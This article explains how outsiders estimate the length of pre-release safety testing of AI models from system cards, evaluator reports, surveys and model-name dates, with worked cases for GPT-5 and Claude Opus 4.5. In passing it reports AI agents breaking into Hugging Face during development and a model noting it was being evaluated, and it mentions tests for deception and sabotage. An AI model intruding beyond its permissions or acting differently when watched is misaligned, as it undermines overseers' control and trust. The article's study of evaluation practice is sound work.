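# How outsiders estimate the length of safety testing before an AI model's release

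## What safety testing before a launch consists of, and what its length can mean

Companies that build large AI models test them for safety before release. Their staff, often with outside specialists, check whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it behaves as intended, and whether its safeguards withstand attack. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), the results help determine whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards to release with it.

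On launch day the developer usually publishes a system card (some companies call it a model card), which describes the model's safeguards, the safety tests the company ran, and their results. The card seldom includes the length of the testing, so outsiders have to work it out from dates. That length can mean different things, because a launch has several plausible first days of testing, more than one tester, and sometimes more than one release date.

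### From training to public release

Developers first train a model on very large amounts of data, then reward it for doing well on tasks (reinforcement learning). During training they save checkpoints, which are copies of the model as it was at one point. Testers often work on a checkpoint while training continues, so the version they test may differ from the one the public gets.

Companies traditionally ran safety checks shortly before release. They now run them throughout development, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes. In the summer of 2026, after its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would require stronger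 evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Because a model built under that rule is tested while it is being trained, no single day marks the end of training and the start of testing.

The developer's own evaluation staff run the main tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company plans to revise, describes two kinds. Every model under the framework goes through scalable evaluations before deployment. These are automated tests that can run overnight, with warning levels that staff set in advance. Deep dives are slower and include expert interviews, laboratory studies and assessments by outside groups. In both kinds, testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because they want to find out what a determined attacker could get from it.

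Companies occasionally publish evidence of such tests. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal evaluations over the previous few days, it could not rule out critical hacking ability in a coming model, Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September. OpenAI was therefore testing Astra for dangerous capabilities at least 27 days before launch, though the announcement does not establish when testing began or whether it was continuous.

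Red teaming overlaps with all this. Red teamers try to make the model misbehave through misleading instructions, role play or the same request in many wordings. OpenAI uses both automated and human attacks, and it draws on a network of outside experts and on cybersecurity firms, according to its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Red teamers can start long before a model is finished and continue after its release. For GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024, they had access to successive snapshots from early March to late June. Those dates come from the system card as reported in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled with an AI model's help and only spot-checked, so it is useful for finding the original documents but does not replace them.

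External evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test the model. The best known are METR, which measures how well models work on their own, Apollo Research, which looks for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, distinguishes outsiders who check the company's own tests from those who bring their own methods or supply expertise the company lacks. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Evaluators also test the versions the company gives them. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, covers a "representative launch candidate" and a second variant with reduced safeguards.

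If a model exceeds a danger threshold in capability tests, the developer adds protections and then has to test those too. Staff and outsiders try to get past the filters and the model's trained refusals, the developer fixes the weaknesses they find, and they try again. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described this cycle of tests and fixes to NPR. The cycle has no set length, and a model that fails its first round will probably spend longer in testing than one that passes. A long test period can therefore mean either that the model had problems or that the developer was careful.

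Then someone has to approve the launch. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. A board committee oversees major releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved (OpenAI, 2025).

A model can be approved more than once, because the developer's own employees usually get it before outsiders do, a stage called internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) places this stage between research and external release, with a safety review before each step. Internal deployment also serves as a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how limited staff use of a long-running model exposed failures that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI suspended access, built new evaluations from the failures, and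 then restored limited use. Whether those weeks of ordinary office work count as testing time depends on how testing is defined, and a company and its critics may well define it differently.

The last step is often a staged release, in which some customers get the model before others. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers to follow within days. A longer first stage has more effect on an estimate of testing length. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) mentions in passing that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a two-week gated rollout, so an estimate that ends at general release would be two weeks longer than one that ends when the first customers got access.

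### Four quantities that share a name

People use "testing time" to mean at least four things. The calendar span runs from the first safety test to release. The access window runs from an evaluator's first access to the model until access ends or the developer releases the model. Active testing time is the part of that window the evaluator spent running and analysing tests. Person-hours are the total hours all the testers worked.

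An access window can be much longer than the testing done within it. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR therefore had access for up to four weeks before the release, but it put its evaluation at three. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the US government's testing centre had a one-week window that included "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming". Both cases are in the list by miclchen, who warns that access seven days before launch does not mean seven days of evaluation. Weekends also affect the count. SecureBio reported that it had Astra for "4 business days (6 calendar days)", and either figure would be accurate.

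True statements about how long a model was tested can differ widely. Suppose a developer, Larkfield, releases a model, Heron, on Monday 1 June. Larkfield's staff ran their first dangerous-capability tests on an early checkpoint on Monday 2 March. An outside evaluator had access from Monday 18 May until launch. Its team of five lost three days getting their software to work with the model, then tested it on Thursday and Friday. On 25 May Larkfield swapped in a newer checkpoint, the one it later released, and the team lost two more days to the change. They tested again on Wednesday and Thursday. Larkfield spent Friday checking their draft for confidential material.

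Larkfield can announce that Heron went through three months of safety testing, the evaluator can write that it had the model for two weeks, and one of the evaluator's staff can tell a reporter that they got four days. All three statements would be true. The five testers worked eight hours a day over those four days, for a total of 160 person-hours. That is about four weeks of work for one person, so "a month of work" would also be defensible.

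A headline that contrasts the three months with the four days also compares Larkfield's whole testing programme with one outside tester's share of it. There may have been no testing on most days of those three months, since Larkfield's staff could have tested on six days in that period or on sixty.

The starting point matters as much as the unit. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a compulsory test period before staff may use a new model. Such a rule has to specify whether the period starts at the first checkpoint, at the final one, or at any checkpoint similar enough to the version that the company deploys. Heron's public version existed for one week before launch. Counting from the start of that week is quite fair if the change of 25 May altered how the model behaves, but harsh if the change was trivial, and outsiders can rarely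 tell which it was.

Person-hours made sense as a measure when testing meant people typing prompts, but an automated suite can put thousands of questions to a model unattended. A fall in human hours from one model to the next may therefore mean less scrutiny or better tools. Comparisons over time have a similar problem. In April 2025, the Financial Times contrasted six months of testing for GPT-4 with days for o3, in a report summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, but the two figures may not have measured the same quantity.

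### Compressed, carried-over, deferred and skipped tests

Outsiders can learn little from the length of testing without some idea of what happened to the individual tests. Four terms help describe this, and critics of a fast launch often confuse them.

A compressed test is one that testers ran in less time than they judged necessary or than earlier practice allowed. SecureBio's work on Astra is a clear example. OpenAI had agreed to five business days, far below the 20 described as often necessary in a voluntary standard for evaluators. SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment and then received a day less than agreed, as NPR found in the nonprofit's own disclosure. The test still took place, but it produced narrower results.

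A carried-over test is a result from an earlier model or checkpoint that stands in for a new test. OpenAI's rules leave a lot of room for this. The *Preparedness Framework* covers incremental updates and smaller models derived from larger ones only if their capabilities rise by an unexpectedly large amount, and the company expects most deployments to need few new safeguards and little new stress-testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties in California and the European Union, does not require an update to the formal risk report for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer". Carrying results over makes good sense when two models are close, because repeating the whole programme would take weeks and teach very little, but showing that they are close also takes testing. A short test period is unremarkable for a minor update but deserves more suspicion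 for a new flagship model if its predecessor's results fill the gaps.

A deferred test is one that the developer runs or completes only after release. The GPT-4o red teaming that continued into late June may include some, but the dates alone do not show whether the later sessions tested features that were already public. Late checking can also be a deliberate choice rather than a missed deadline. OpenAI argues in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that many risks of harmful manipulation, such as covert influence campaigns, are better handled by monitoring after launch than by evaluations before it.

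The most serious of the four charges is that a developer skipped a test, meaning that nobody ran a test required by the developer's own policy, a commitment or a law. OpenAI's framework requires the automated suite for every covered model, so launching one without it would count as skipping a test. Launching without an outside evaluation probably would not, because the framework promises one only when OpenAI judges that a deployment warrants it and when it is "available and feasible". No law requires one either. According to NPR, the EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not oblige them to. Whether a test was skipped therefore largely depends on the wording of company policies. Twelve companies published such policies after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and lawmakers increasingly treat them as a way to hold the companies to account, according to *Evaluating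 AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

### Why the length stays private, and who wants to know it

Companies don't publish the length of their safety testing partly for an innocent reason. If a company's tests begin during training, overlap one another and continue after launch, it has no single number to publish, and any number it picked would be open to the objections above.

Companies also withhold details of their testing for reasons of confidentiality. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise what it discloses to protect intellectual property or safety. Outside evaluators work under similar limits. When Apollo Research agreed in November 2026 to assess OpenAI from the inside, the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* allowed the company to request redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding was unfavourable.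 A detailed test calendar would also help rivals estimate a company's development schedule, which is reason enough to withhold it even if the testing was exemplary.

Governments have not forced developers to be more open about their testing, and in one respect they have added to the secrecy. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a framework under which developers give officials access to new models for up to thirty days before release. De Mooy notes that it doesn't require anyone to tell the public what the officials do in that time, and that the White House has decided to keep the framework itself secret.

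Regulators want to know how long testing took because haste can be evidence against a developer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general alleged a culture that put growth and "rapid model development" ahead of safety. Regulators need to distinguish a fast test from a skipped one, since only skipping a test clearly breaks a rule. Customers have a narrower interest and mostly need to know whether the tests covered the version now on sale. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, counts business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of AI evaluation reports.

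Journalists tend to want one number to compare with last year's, a comparison that is especially easy to get wrong because "testing time" has four meanings. Researchers want more detail. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, arguing that public trust depends on knowing what an evaluation tests, how the testers conducted it and how its results informed the decision to release. A researcher needs these details to judge whether four days was enough for a particular test, because even an exact length doesn't show how good the testing was.

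## Where the dates come from and how far to trust them

Estimating how long a model was tested requires a start date and an end date. The end date is usually easier to find, since companies announce their launches. For the start date, some sources give the day a tester began work, while others only show that the model existed by a certain day. Outsiders often treat these as the same thing, which makes the estimate wrong by weeks for some models.

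Launch dates can be unreliable too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists OpenAI's o3 with a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025, 117 days later. Whether a test run in March 2025 counts as pre-release depends on which date is used. The April date is better for most purposes, because that is when customers could use the model. Developers' changelogs are a good source for such dates, but companies do edit them. In Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, an entry for 13 August 2025 recommends switching to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company launched on 29 September, so someone must have changed the entry afterwards. An archived copy is safer when a few days would affect the conclusion.

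### Evaluators' own reports

The best dates come from evaluators who publish when they received a model and when they stopped testing it. METR did this for OpenAI's o1 models in 2024. It received o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview on 3 September, and tested both until 9 September, according to the METR report that miclchen quotes. OpenAI launched them on 12 September. METR had six days with o1-preview, and OpenAI then had three days to act on the results before launch.

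Dates are more useful than durations because people round durations. METR said its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, took two weeks. METR's timeline shows a first checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and preliminary findings ten days later, on 14 November. Some work presumably continued after that, but a reader with only one of the two figures wouldn't know it.

Evaluators with thin results can blame a short testing window, so they may describe it more negatively than the company would. The dates are harder to distort, because the company has its own record of when it granted access.

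Companies also have some control over what evaluators publish. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI said in its answers for the index that results from the pre-release period are covered by a confidentiality agreement and need its approval before publication. It also quoted METR's statement that this review had not changed METR's conclusions. Google DeepMind writes its own summaries of evaluators' findings and decides their final wording, so outsiders have much less information from which to take dates.

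An evaluator's report can only show when that evaluator worked, and the developer's staff may have started testing months earlier. Access also doesn't prove that an evaluator tested the model. OpenAI gave METR early access to GPT-5.5, but METR chose not to evaluate that model directly because it was short of capacity and already had a longer-term assessment under way with OpenAI.

### Dated sentences in system cards

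System cards sometimes contain equally precise dates. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, SecureBio assessed two checkpoints from 2 to 9 April 2026. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, the UK AI Security Institute started testing on 13 November 2025 and continued for eight days, which would mean it finished four days before the launch on 24 November. Developers write the cards, but evaluators can read them and object, so it would be foolish for a developer to publish an outright false date.

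Loose wording is a more realistic danger. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI wrote that it "began recruiting external experts" in August 2022, about seven months before the launch. A hasty reader could easily mistake this for seven months of testing, but the sentence doesn't establish when any of those experts first used the model. In its technical report on Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google wrote that outside testers had "a number of weeks", which is too vague for a precise estimate.

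Cards can also give a start date without an end date. Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. miclchen notes that Apollo has indicated its testing window was shorter than the twelve days between the first checkpoint and the launch. The release date is only an upper limit on when an evaluator stopped pre-release work. The same card does give the UK institute's testing time, which was three working days.

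### What companies answer when asked

The Future of Life Institute surveys companies, asking for the longest period that any external evaluator had continuous access to their most capable public model before deployment. Companies choose from five options: more than five weeks, more than three, more than two, more than one, or less than one. The institute interprets "more than two weeks" as "more than two and up to three", reasonably assuming that a company with a longer figure would have picked a higher option.

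Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five companies answered the November 2025 survey. The table shows the Future of Life Institute's 2025 results alongside those in the July 2026 edition.

| Company | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: over 2 and up to 3 weeks | GPT-5.5: over 2 and up to 3 weeks | METR's report for GPT-5; SecureBio's dates for GPT-5.5, in part |
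| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro: over 3 and up to 5 weeks | Gemini 3.1 Pro: over 2 and up to 3 weeks | None in 2025, when it named no evaluators; it named three in 2026 but wrote the summary itself |
| xAI | Grok 4: over 5 weeks | Did not take part | None, evaluators unnamed |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: no length | Claude Opus 4.7: no length | For Sonnet 4.5, a dated sentence in the system card |
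| Meta | Llama 4: no information | Muse Spark: no length | None |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6: no length | GLM-5: commissioned no external tests | Nothing to check |

OpenAI's answer for GPT-5 is the easiest to test. METR's three weeks of evaluation are consistent with it. But METR first got access four weeks before the launch, and if it kept that access throughout, the period would fall in the next band up. OpenAI may have counted the time METR spent working, or METR's access may have ended before release day.

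The answer for GPT-5.5 is harder to check. SecureBio's eight days neither confirm nor contradict it, because the question concerns the longest access any evaluator had, and OpenAI also used Apollo, Irregular (a security firm) and two government institutes. The maximum doesn't show how long most testers had. A company could give one evaluator three weeks and five others two days each, and still tick "more than two weeks".

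Google DeepMind dropped from one band to a lower one, but the bands are so wide that its testing time could have fallen by anything from about a day to nearly three weeks. The models also aren't quite comparable, because Google DeepMind told the institute that it regards Gemini 3 Pro as its latest new flagship for the purposes of its safety framework, which makes Gemini 3.1 Pro an update.

The 2025 figure may also cover testing done after a preview of the model was public. According to the institute's entry, the evaluators had access to the Gemini 2.5 Pro preview labelled 05-06. By Epoch AI's dates, Google released that preview to the public on 6 May 2025 and the finished model on 17 June. If the three to five weeks fell between those dates, outside developers had the preview at the same time as the evaluators, and "pre-deployment" is only loosely accurate. The entry is also consistent with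 the weeks falling before 6 May, in which case this problem doesn't arise.

xAI gave the longest answer and the least to check it against. It told the institute that outside evaluators had access for more than five weeks and could publish after company review, but it didn't name them. This may be true. Still, it would be a mistake to conclude that Grok 4 had more outside testing than GPT-5. Anthropic is almost the opposite case: it left the length out of its answer, but its cards give days for named evaluators, which are better evidence than a band.

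The 2026 edition also needs care because it appears to contain clerical errors. The heading above the testing questions lists the 2025 models, but the answers below it concern newer ones. A remark about changes made to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing appears in OpenAI's column, so OpenAI's answer on whether it released the version it had tested is unusable until someone corrects the table. The testing bands are probably sound, since OpenAI's other answers in that part of the survey clearly refer to GPT-5.5.

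### Dates inside model names

Software developers who build on a model refer to it by an exact name, which often ends in a date. On launch day, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* told developers to use "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". People have treated such a date as the day the model was finished, and the time between that date and launch as the time available for testing.

The method is easy to try on models with known launch dates. The Claude names below come from Anthropic's *Models overview*. Their launch dates come from Anthropic's release notes, except for the Opus 4.5 date, which comes from SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new flagship Claude Opus 4.5 model* (2025). The OpenAI dates come from Epoch AI.

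| Model | Date in the name | Launch | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 6 October 2025 | 7 October 2025 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 October 2025 | 15 October 2025 | 14 |
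| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 23 |

The date in an OpenAI model's name is usually its release date. The two dates match for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and differ by a day for GPT-5 Pro. The full o1 model has 17 December 2024 in its name but was first published on 5 December. Because OpenAI's dates mostly repeat the release date, they contain no information about testing.

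The dates in Anthropic's model names are an unreliable guide to testing time, even though some of the gaps between those dates and launch are about as long as one would expect a final round of testing to be. Sonnet 4.5's name contains its launch date, so the method gives it no testing time, yet the UK AI Security Institute had an early snapshot on 22 September, a week before launch. For Opus 4.5, the method gives too long a period. The date in its name is 23 days before launch, but the UK institute began testing twelve days after that date and tested for eight days.

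A 2025 version of Anthropic's model documentation calls the dates in model names snapshot dates and says that models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform and don't change. It doesn't specify what happened on that date. Training might have ended then, or an engineer might just have labelled the version, so the date shows at most when the company labelled it. Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 are both dated the first of a month, and Opus 4.5's date, 1 November 2025, was a Saturday, so it seems at least possible that the dates are just convenient labels.

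Databases sometimes copy that date into the release column. A model-tracking site's page on Claude Opus 4.5 gives the release as 1 November 2025, more than three weeks early. Anyone who relied on it would conclude that the UK institute began testing twelve days after release, when it actually began before release, and might wrongly accuse Anthropic of delaying the test. One of Epoch AI's tables contains a milder error, giving Claude 3 Opus a release date of 29 February 2024, the date in the model's name, next to a publication date of 4 March.

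The method no longer works on new Claude models. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the company dropped dates from its model names with the 4.6 generation in early 2026. For example, Claude Fable 5.2, launched on 9 November 2026, is named "claude-fable-5-2".

### Sightings, file timestamps and leaks

Some models appear in public under false names before their launch. On Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, visitors compare answers from two unidentified models and vote for the better one. Developers also use the site to try out unreleased versions. In late April and early May 2024, visitors came across chatbots with names like "gpt2-chatbot". When OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May, one of its researchers confirmed that the company had been testing a version of the model there.

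A confirmed sighting proves that a working version existed by that day, but not when safety testing began. For GPT-4o, the sighting date would have been a poor estimate of the start, since red teamers had had access since early March. Until the developer confirms a sighting, the model's identity is also a guess, because models often misidentify themselves when asked and a company can enter several variants and release none of them. A sighting is therefore most useful for checking other claims. For example, an April sighting would refute a company's statement that a model had not existed until May.

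Developers usually publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, on Hugging Face, where a public history shows when someone added or changed each file. The weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, must have been final when the developer uploaded them. If the upload came nine days before the announcement, the developer had the final weights for at least nine days before announcing the model, though it may have finished and tested them long before the upload.

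These timestamps are less reliable than they look. Developers can upload a model to a private page and make it public later, and the software that records changes can take its date from the uploader's computer. Correcting a file later also replaces the date shown first, so outsiders need to check the full history. Even careful databases can list two dates for one model. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, as published on 24 December 2024 and released on 26 December. There may also be no known test to which outsiders can link these dates. The Future of Life Institute found no public mention of external pre-release testing for the current models of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral.

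Leaked launch dates are even less direct evidence, because they record a company's plan. The April 2025 Financial Times report that contrasted GPT-4's six months of testing with days for o3 also said OpenAI hoped to release o3 as early as the following week, which it did. An outsider who knows when testing started can use such a leak to estimate how much time the company expected to give its testers. Leakers also have motives, and a source who thinks a launch is too hasty is likely to remember the tester who had the least time. METR reported three weeks of work on o3 and the smaller o4-mini, so "days" can't have been true of every tester.

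### Using the Substack compilation

Someone researching a new case will probably find miclchen's spot-checked list of testing timelines on Substack before any of the original documents. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for the list in 2026, and one entry covers that model's own testing.

The list has 13 entries: eight for OpenAI, four for Anthropic and one for Google DeepMind. It includes only models for which someone disclosed at least an approximate duration, and miclchen warns that these may not represent the industry. This selection could bias the list in either direction, because evaluators have most reason to disclose a short testing period and companies a long one. An average of the entries would therefore be a poor estimate of typical testing time.

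The entries measure different things, so the list can't show whether testing has become shorter over the years. The GPT-4 entry starts when recruitment began, the GPT-4o entry covers a period of red teaming that continued after the launch, and the GPT-4.5 entry covers seven days of access to an earlier checkpoint.

The entry for o3 and o4-mini shows why each entry has to be checked against its source. It lists METR's three weeks alongside a sentence from OpenAI's system card: "This work spanned 15 days." The two figures match if the card means working days and differ by six days if it means calendar days. The quotation alone also doesn't identify whose work it describes, so it may not be METR's. The surrounding paragraph in the card should settle that quickly, and the card should also show which checkpoint the tester had and whether the dates refer to access or to testing.

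### Which source to prefer

For estimating the length of testing, the sources rank roughly as follows.

1. Evaluators' reports that give both a start and an end. The people who did the work wrote them, and the company can dispute the dates.
2. System-card sentences with both dates. These are nearly as good, but the developer decides which testers to mention. A start without an end is worth much less.
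3. Survey answers. They do concern testing, but a company chooses its own band and nobody audits it. An answer that leaves the evaluators unnamed belongs near the bottom of this list.
4. File timestamps, for open-weight models only. They date the exact files that the public received.
5. Confirmed sightings before launch, which show that some version of the model was working.
6. Dates in model names, which are sometimes just the launch date again.
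7. Leaked launch dates, which show what a company intended at the time of the leak.

Court records can be more reliable than most of these sources, but few launches end up in court. An entry in miclchen's list is as reliable as the document behind it, once someone has checked that document.

Choosing the higher-ranked source doesn't settle every disagreement, because two sources may describe different testers or different versions of a model. For Claude Opus 4.5, the date in the model's name suggests 23 days of testing, while the system card gives eight. Eight days is the right figure for the UK AI Security Institute's testing, but neither number is an estimate of how long Anthropic's own staff tested the model.

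## Turning dates into a range for the length of testing

For most launches, outsiders know one date precisely and the other only vaguely. A system card may give the day an evaluator received a model but not the day testing ended, or it may give the length of testing without any dates. Any single figure then depends on a guess, so it is safer to work out the shortest and longest periods consistent with the evidence.

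Suppose testing began no earlier than s1 and no later than s2, and ended no earlier than e1 and no later than e2. Its length then lies between these limits:

max(0, e1 − s2) ≤ length of testing ≤ e2 − s1

The shortest possible period runs from the latest possible start to the earliest possible end. If the earliest end comes before the latest start, this gives a negative number, which the formula replaces with zero. The longest possible period runs from the earliest start to the latest end.

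For example, if an evaluator began between 1 and 5 March and stopped between 12 and 20 March, it tested for at least 7 days and at most 19. These limits are 12 days apart because the start date is uncertain by four days and the end date by eight, so more research into the end date would help most. The midpoint, 13 days, isn't a best estimate, because nothing in the dates makes it likelier than either limit.

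Vague release dates widen the range in the same way. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) gives the release date of Claude Sonnet 5.5 only as "September 2026". Using that as the end of testing adds 29 days to the range, but the launch announcement should give the exact day.

### Where the four dates come from

The earliest date testing could have started is usually the day the evaluator received the model. To set the latest possible start, an outsider needs proof that testing was under way, such as a dated result. The earliest testing could have ended is the last day the evaluator is known to have been working on it. The lower limit is the time between the latest start and the earliest end, but evaluators rarely publish either date, so this limit is often zero.

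The release date can serve as the latest possible end date when estimating how long testing lasted before release, but not when estimating how long an evaluator tested the model altogether, because testing can continue after release. GPT-4o's red teamers continued for weeks after its launch. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, but its full paper, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), includes one comparison that used the released version because of "availability issues".

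Sometimes outsiders can set the latest possible end of testing earlier than the release date. If a company publishes an evaluator's findings in a system card on launch day, the evaluator must have finished the tests behind them at least slightly earlier.

The formula always gives elapsed time, including weekends and days lost to broken software. Active testing time can be shorter than that but not longer.

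### Counting the days: o1 and o3

METR's work on OpenAI's first o1 models is the easiest case, because the start and end dates are exact and the range is a single number. By METR's dates, testing lasted 12 days for o1-mini (28 August to 9 September 2024) and 6 days for o1-preview (3 to 9 September). The periods overlap, so METR spent 12 days on the pair rather than 18, and its staff had both models to test for the last six.

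Subtracting the dates gives six days for o1-preview but leaves out one of the two end days, so METR may have worked on seven dates, five of them working days. For o1-mini, counting both end days gives 13 dates, or eight working days after excluding two weekends and Labor Day.

miclchen's list of testing timelines mixes these conventions. It gives 6 days for o1-preview, which is a subtraction, and 8 days for SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, which counts both ends. A consistent method would give 6 and 7, or 7 and 8. An extra day hardly matters in a two-month programme, but it matters a good deal in a six-day one.

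It is harder to tell how long METR tested o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's system card gives a figure of "15 days", and the surrounding paragraph makes clear that this refers to METR's work on earlier checkpoints of both models. METR gives a figure of three weeks, which is the same length if OpenAI counted only weekdays.

That explanation is plausible, but neither source confirms it. OpenAI didn't specify working days, and "spanned" more naturally suggests calendar days. METR may have included time spent writing its report. It may also have rounded up, since any 15 consecutive days fall in at least three calendar weeks. Until one of them clarifies the point, the range is 15 to 21 calendar days. (OpenAI's website also dates this card 1 March 2024, more than a year before o3's launch, so the date at the top of a page needs checking too.)

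### GPT-5: four weeks of access, three of evaluation

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, according to Goldman's same-day article, *Will GPT-5 let OpenAI break away from the pack?* (2025). The METR timeline in miclchen's list shows that METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July and shared preliminary results with OpenAI on 1 August.

The start date of METR's access is therefore exact. Access ended between 1 August, if METR lost it on delivering its results, and 7 August, if METR kept it until release. The window was therefore 22 to 28 calendar days long. In business days, it was 17 through 1 August, or 20 if access lasted until the day before release. The lower figures assume that METR still had the model on the day it shared its results. This is likely, since the results were preliminary, but the timeline doesn't confirm it.

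Those three business days could matter because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes. METR had access to GPT-5 for either 17 or 20 business days, depending on when the access ended, and nobody has published that date. METR says the evaluation took three weeks, which is about 15 business days.

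METR shared its preliminary results with OpenAI on a Friday, and OpenAI launched the model the following Thursday, so the company had three full working days to respond.

The claim that GPT-5 had three weeks of testing is true of METR's evaluation but of few others. The AI red team at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, spent "several weeks" testing multiple checkpoints and used more than 70 experts. miclchen also lists two weeks for a red team that worked on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

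The number of days also doesn't show how much an evaluator could do in that time. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Transformer for its article *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that increased access and better evaluation science had allowed a more meaningful evaluation than with past models. Charnock and colleagues treat time as only one part of access, alongside how deeply evaluators can examine the model and what the company tells them about it.

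METR's 28 calendar days on GPT-5 included between 17 and 20 working days. If its 15 days on o3 were working days, its time rose by only two to five working days, and comparing 15 with 28 would make it seem to have nearly doubled.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5

The UK AI Security Institute received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Monday 22 September 2025, and Anthropic launched the model the next Monday. The institute therefore had at most seven days to test the model before release, five of them working days. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* does not give the institute's start or end date for testing, so the formula's lower limit is zero.

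The institute did test the model, and reported that the snapshot remarked unprompted on being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, against 3.5% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4. The lower limit of zero means only that the dates can't rule out a very short test. The institute called its work preliminary, and Anthropic wrote that the institute and Apollo Research had supplied their summaries "on fairly short notice". The card has no access date for Apollo, so the formula gives no upper limit for Apollo's window.

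Charnock and colleagues give the outside evaluators' time with this model as "less than a week" in a footnote and "1 week" in the main text, citing Anthropic's card for both. Both figures could be right for the British institute, which may have had access for seven days but needed to finish testing sooner to get its findings into the card. miclchen repeats the footnote's wording and credits it to a different team. The only date behind any of these statements is 22 September, but an outsider could easily mistake them for three sources in agreement.

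The UK institute's eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 started on 13 November, according to its statement in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), and the model launched on Monday 24 November. If the institute counted calendar days and included the first, it finished on Thursday 20 November. That was four days before the launch, but it left Anthropic only one full working day and a weekend. If the institute meant eight full days after the 13th, it finished on Friday 21 November and left Anthropic only the weekend.

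The institute could have meant working days, but calendar days are much more likely. The eighth working day was 24 November, the same day Anthropic published the institute's conclusions in the card.

One working day is less alarming than it sounds because it covers only the time after testing ended. Anthropic may have heard about problems during testing. The findings also required little action, since the institute found no instance of the model sabotaging safety research. A serious finding on 20 November would have made the launch date hard to keep.

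### Why an outside window doesn't measure internal testing

The British dates show that at least one safety test of Opus 4.5 was under way on 13 November, so the model's safety testing as a whole began at least 11 days before release.

An outside evaluator can't start until the company hands over a model, while the company's staff can test any checkpoint. Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in the Opus 4.5 card, testing multiple snapshots from throughout training as well as the final release candidate. Exercises that needed more time used an earlier snapshot. In one, biology experts had four days to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, with or without the model's help, compared with two days in the equivalent trial for Claude Opus 4. In another, a biosecurity specialist had two days of conversation with the model.

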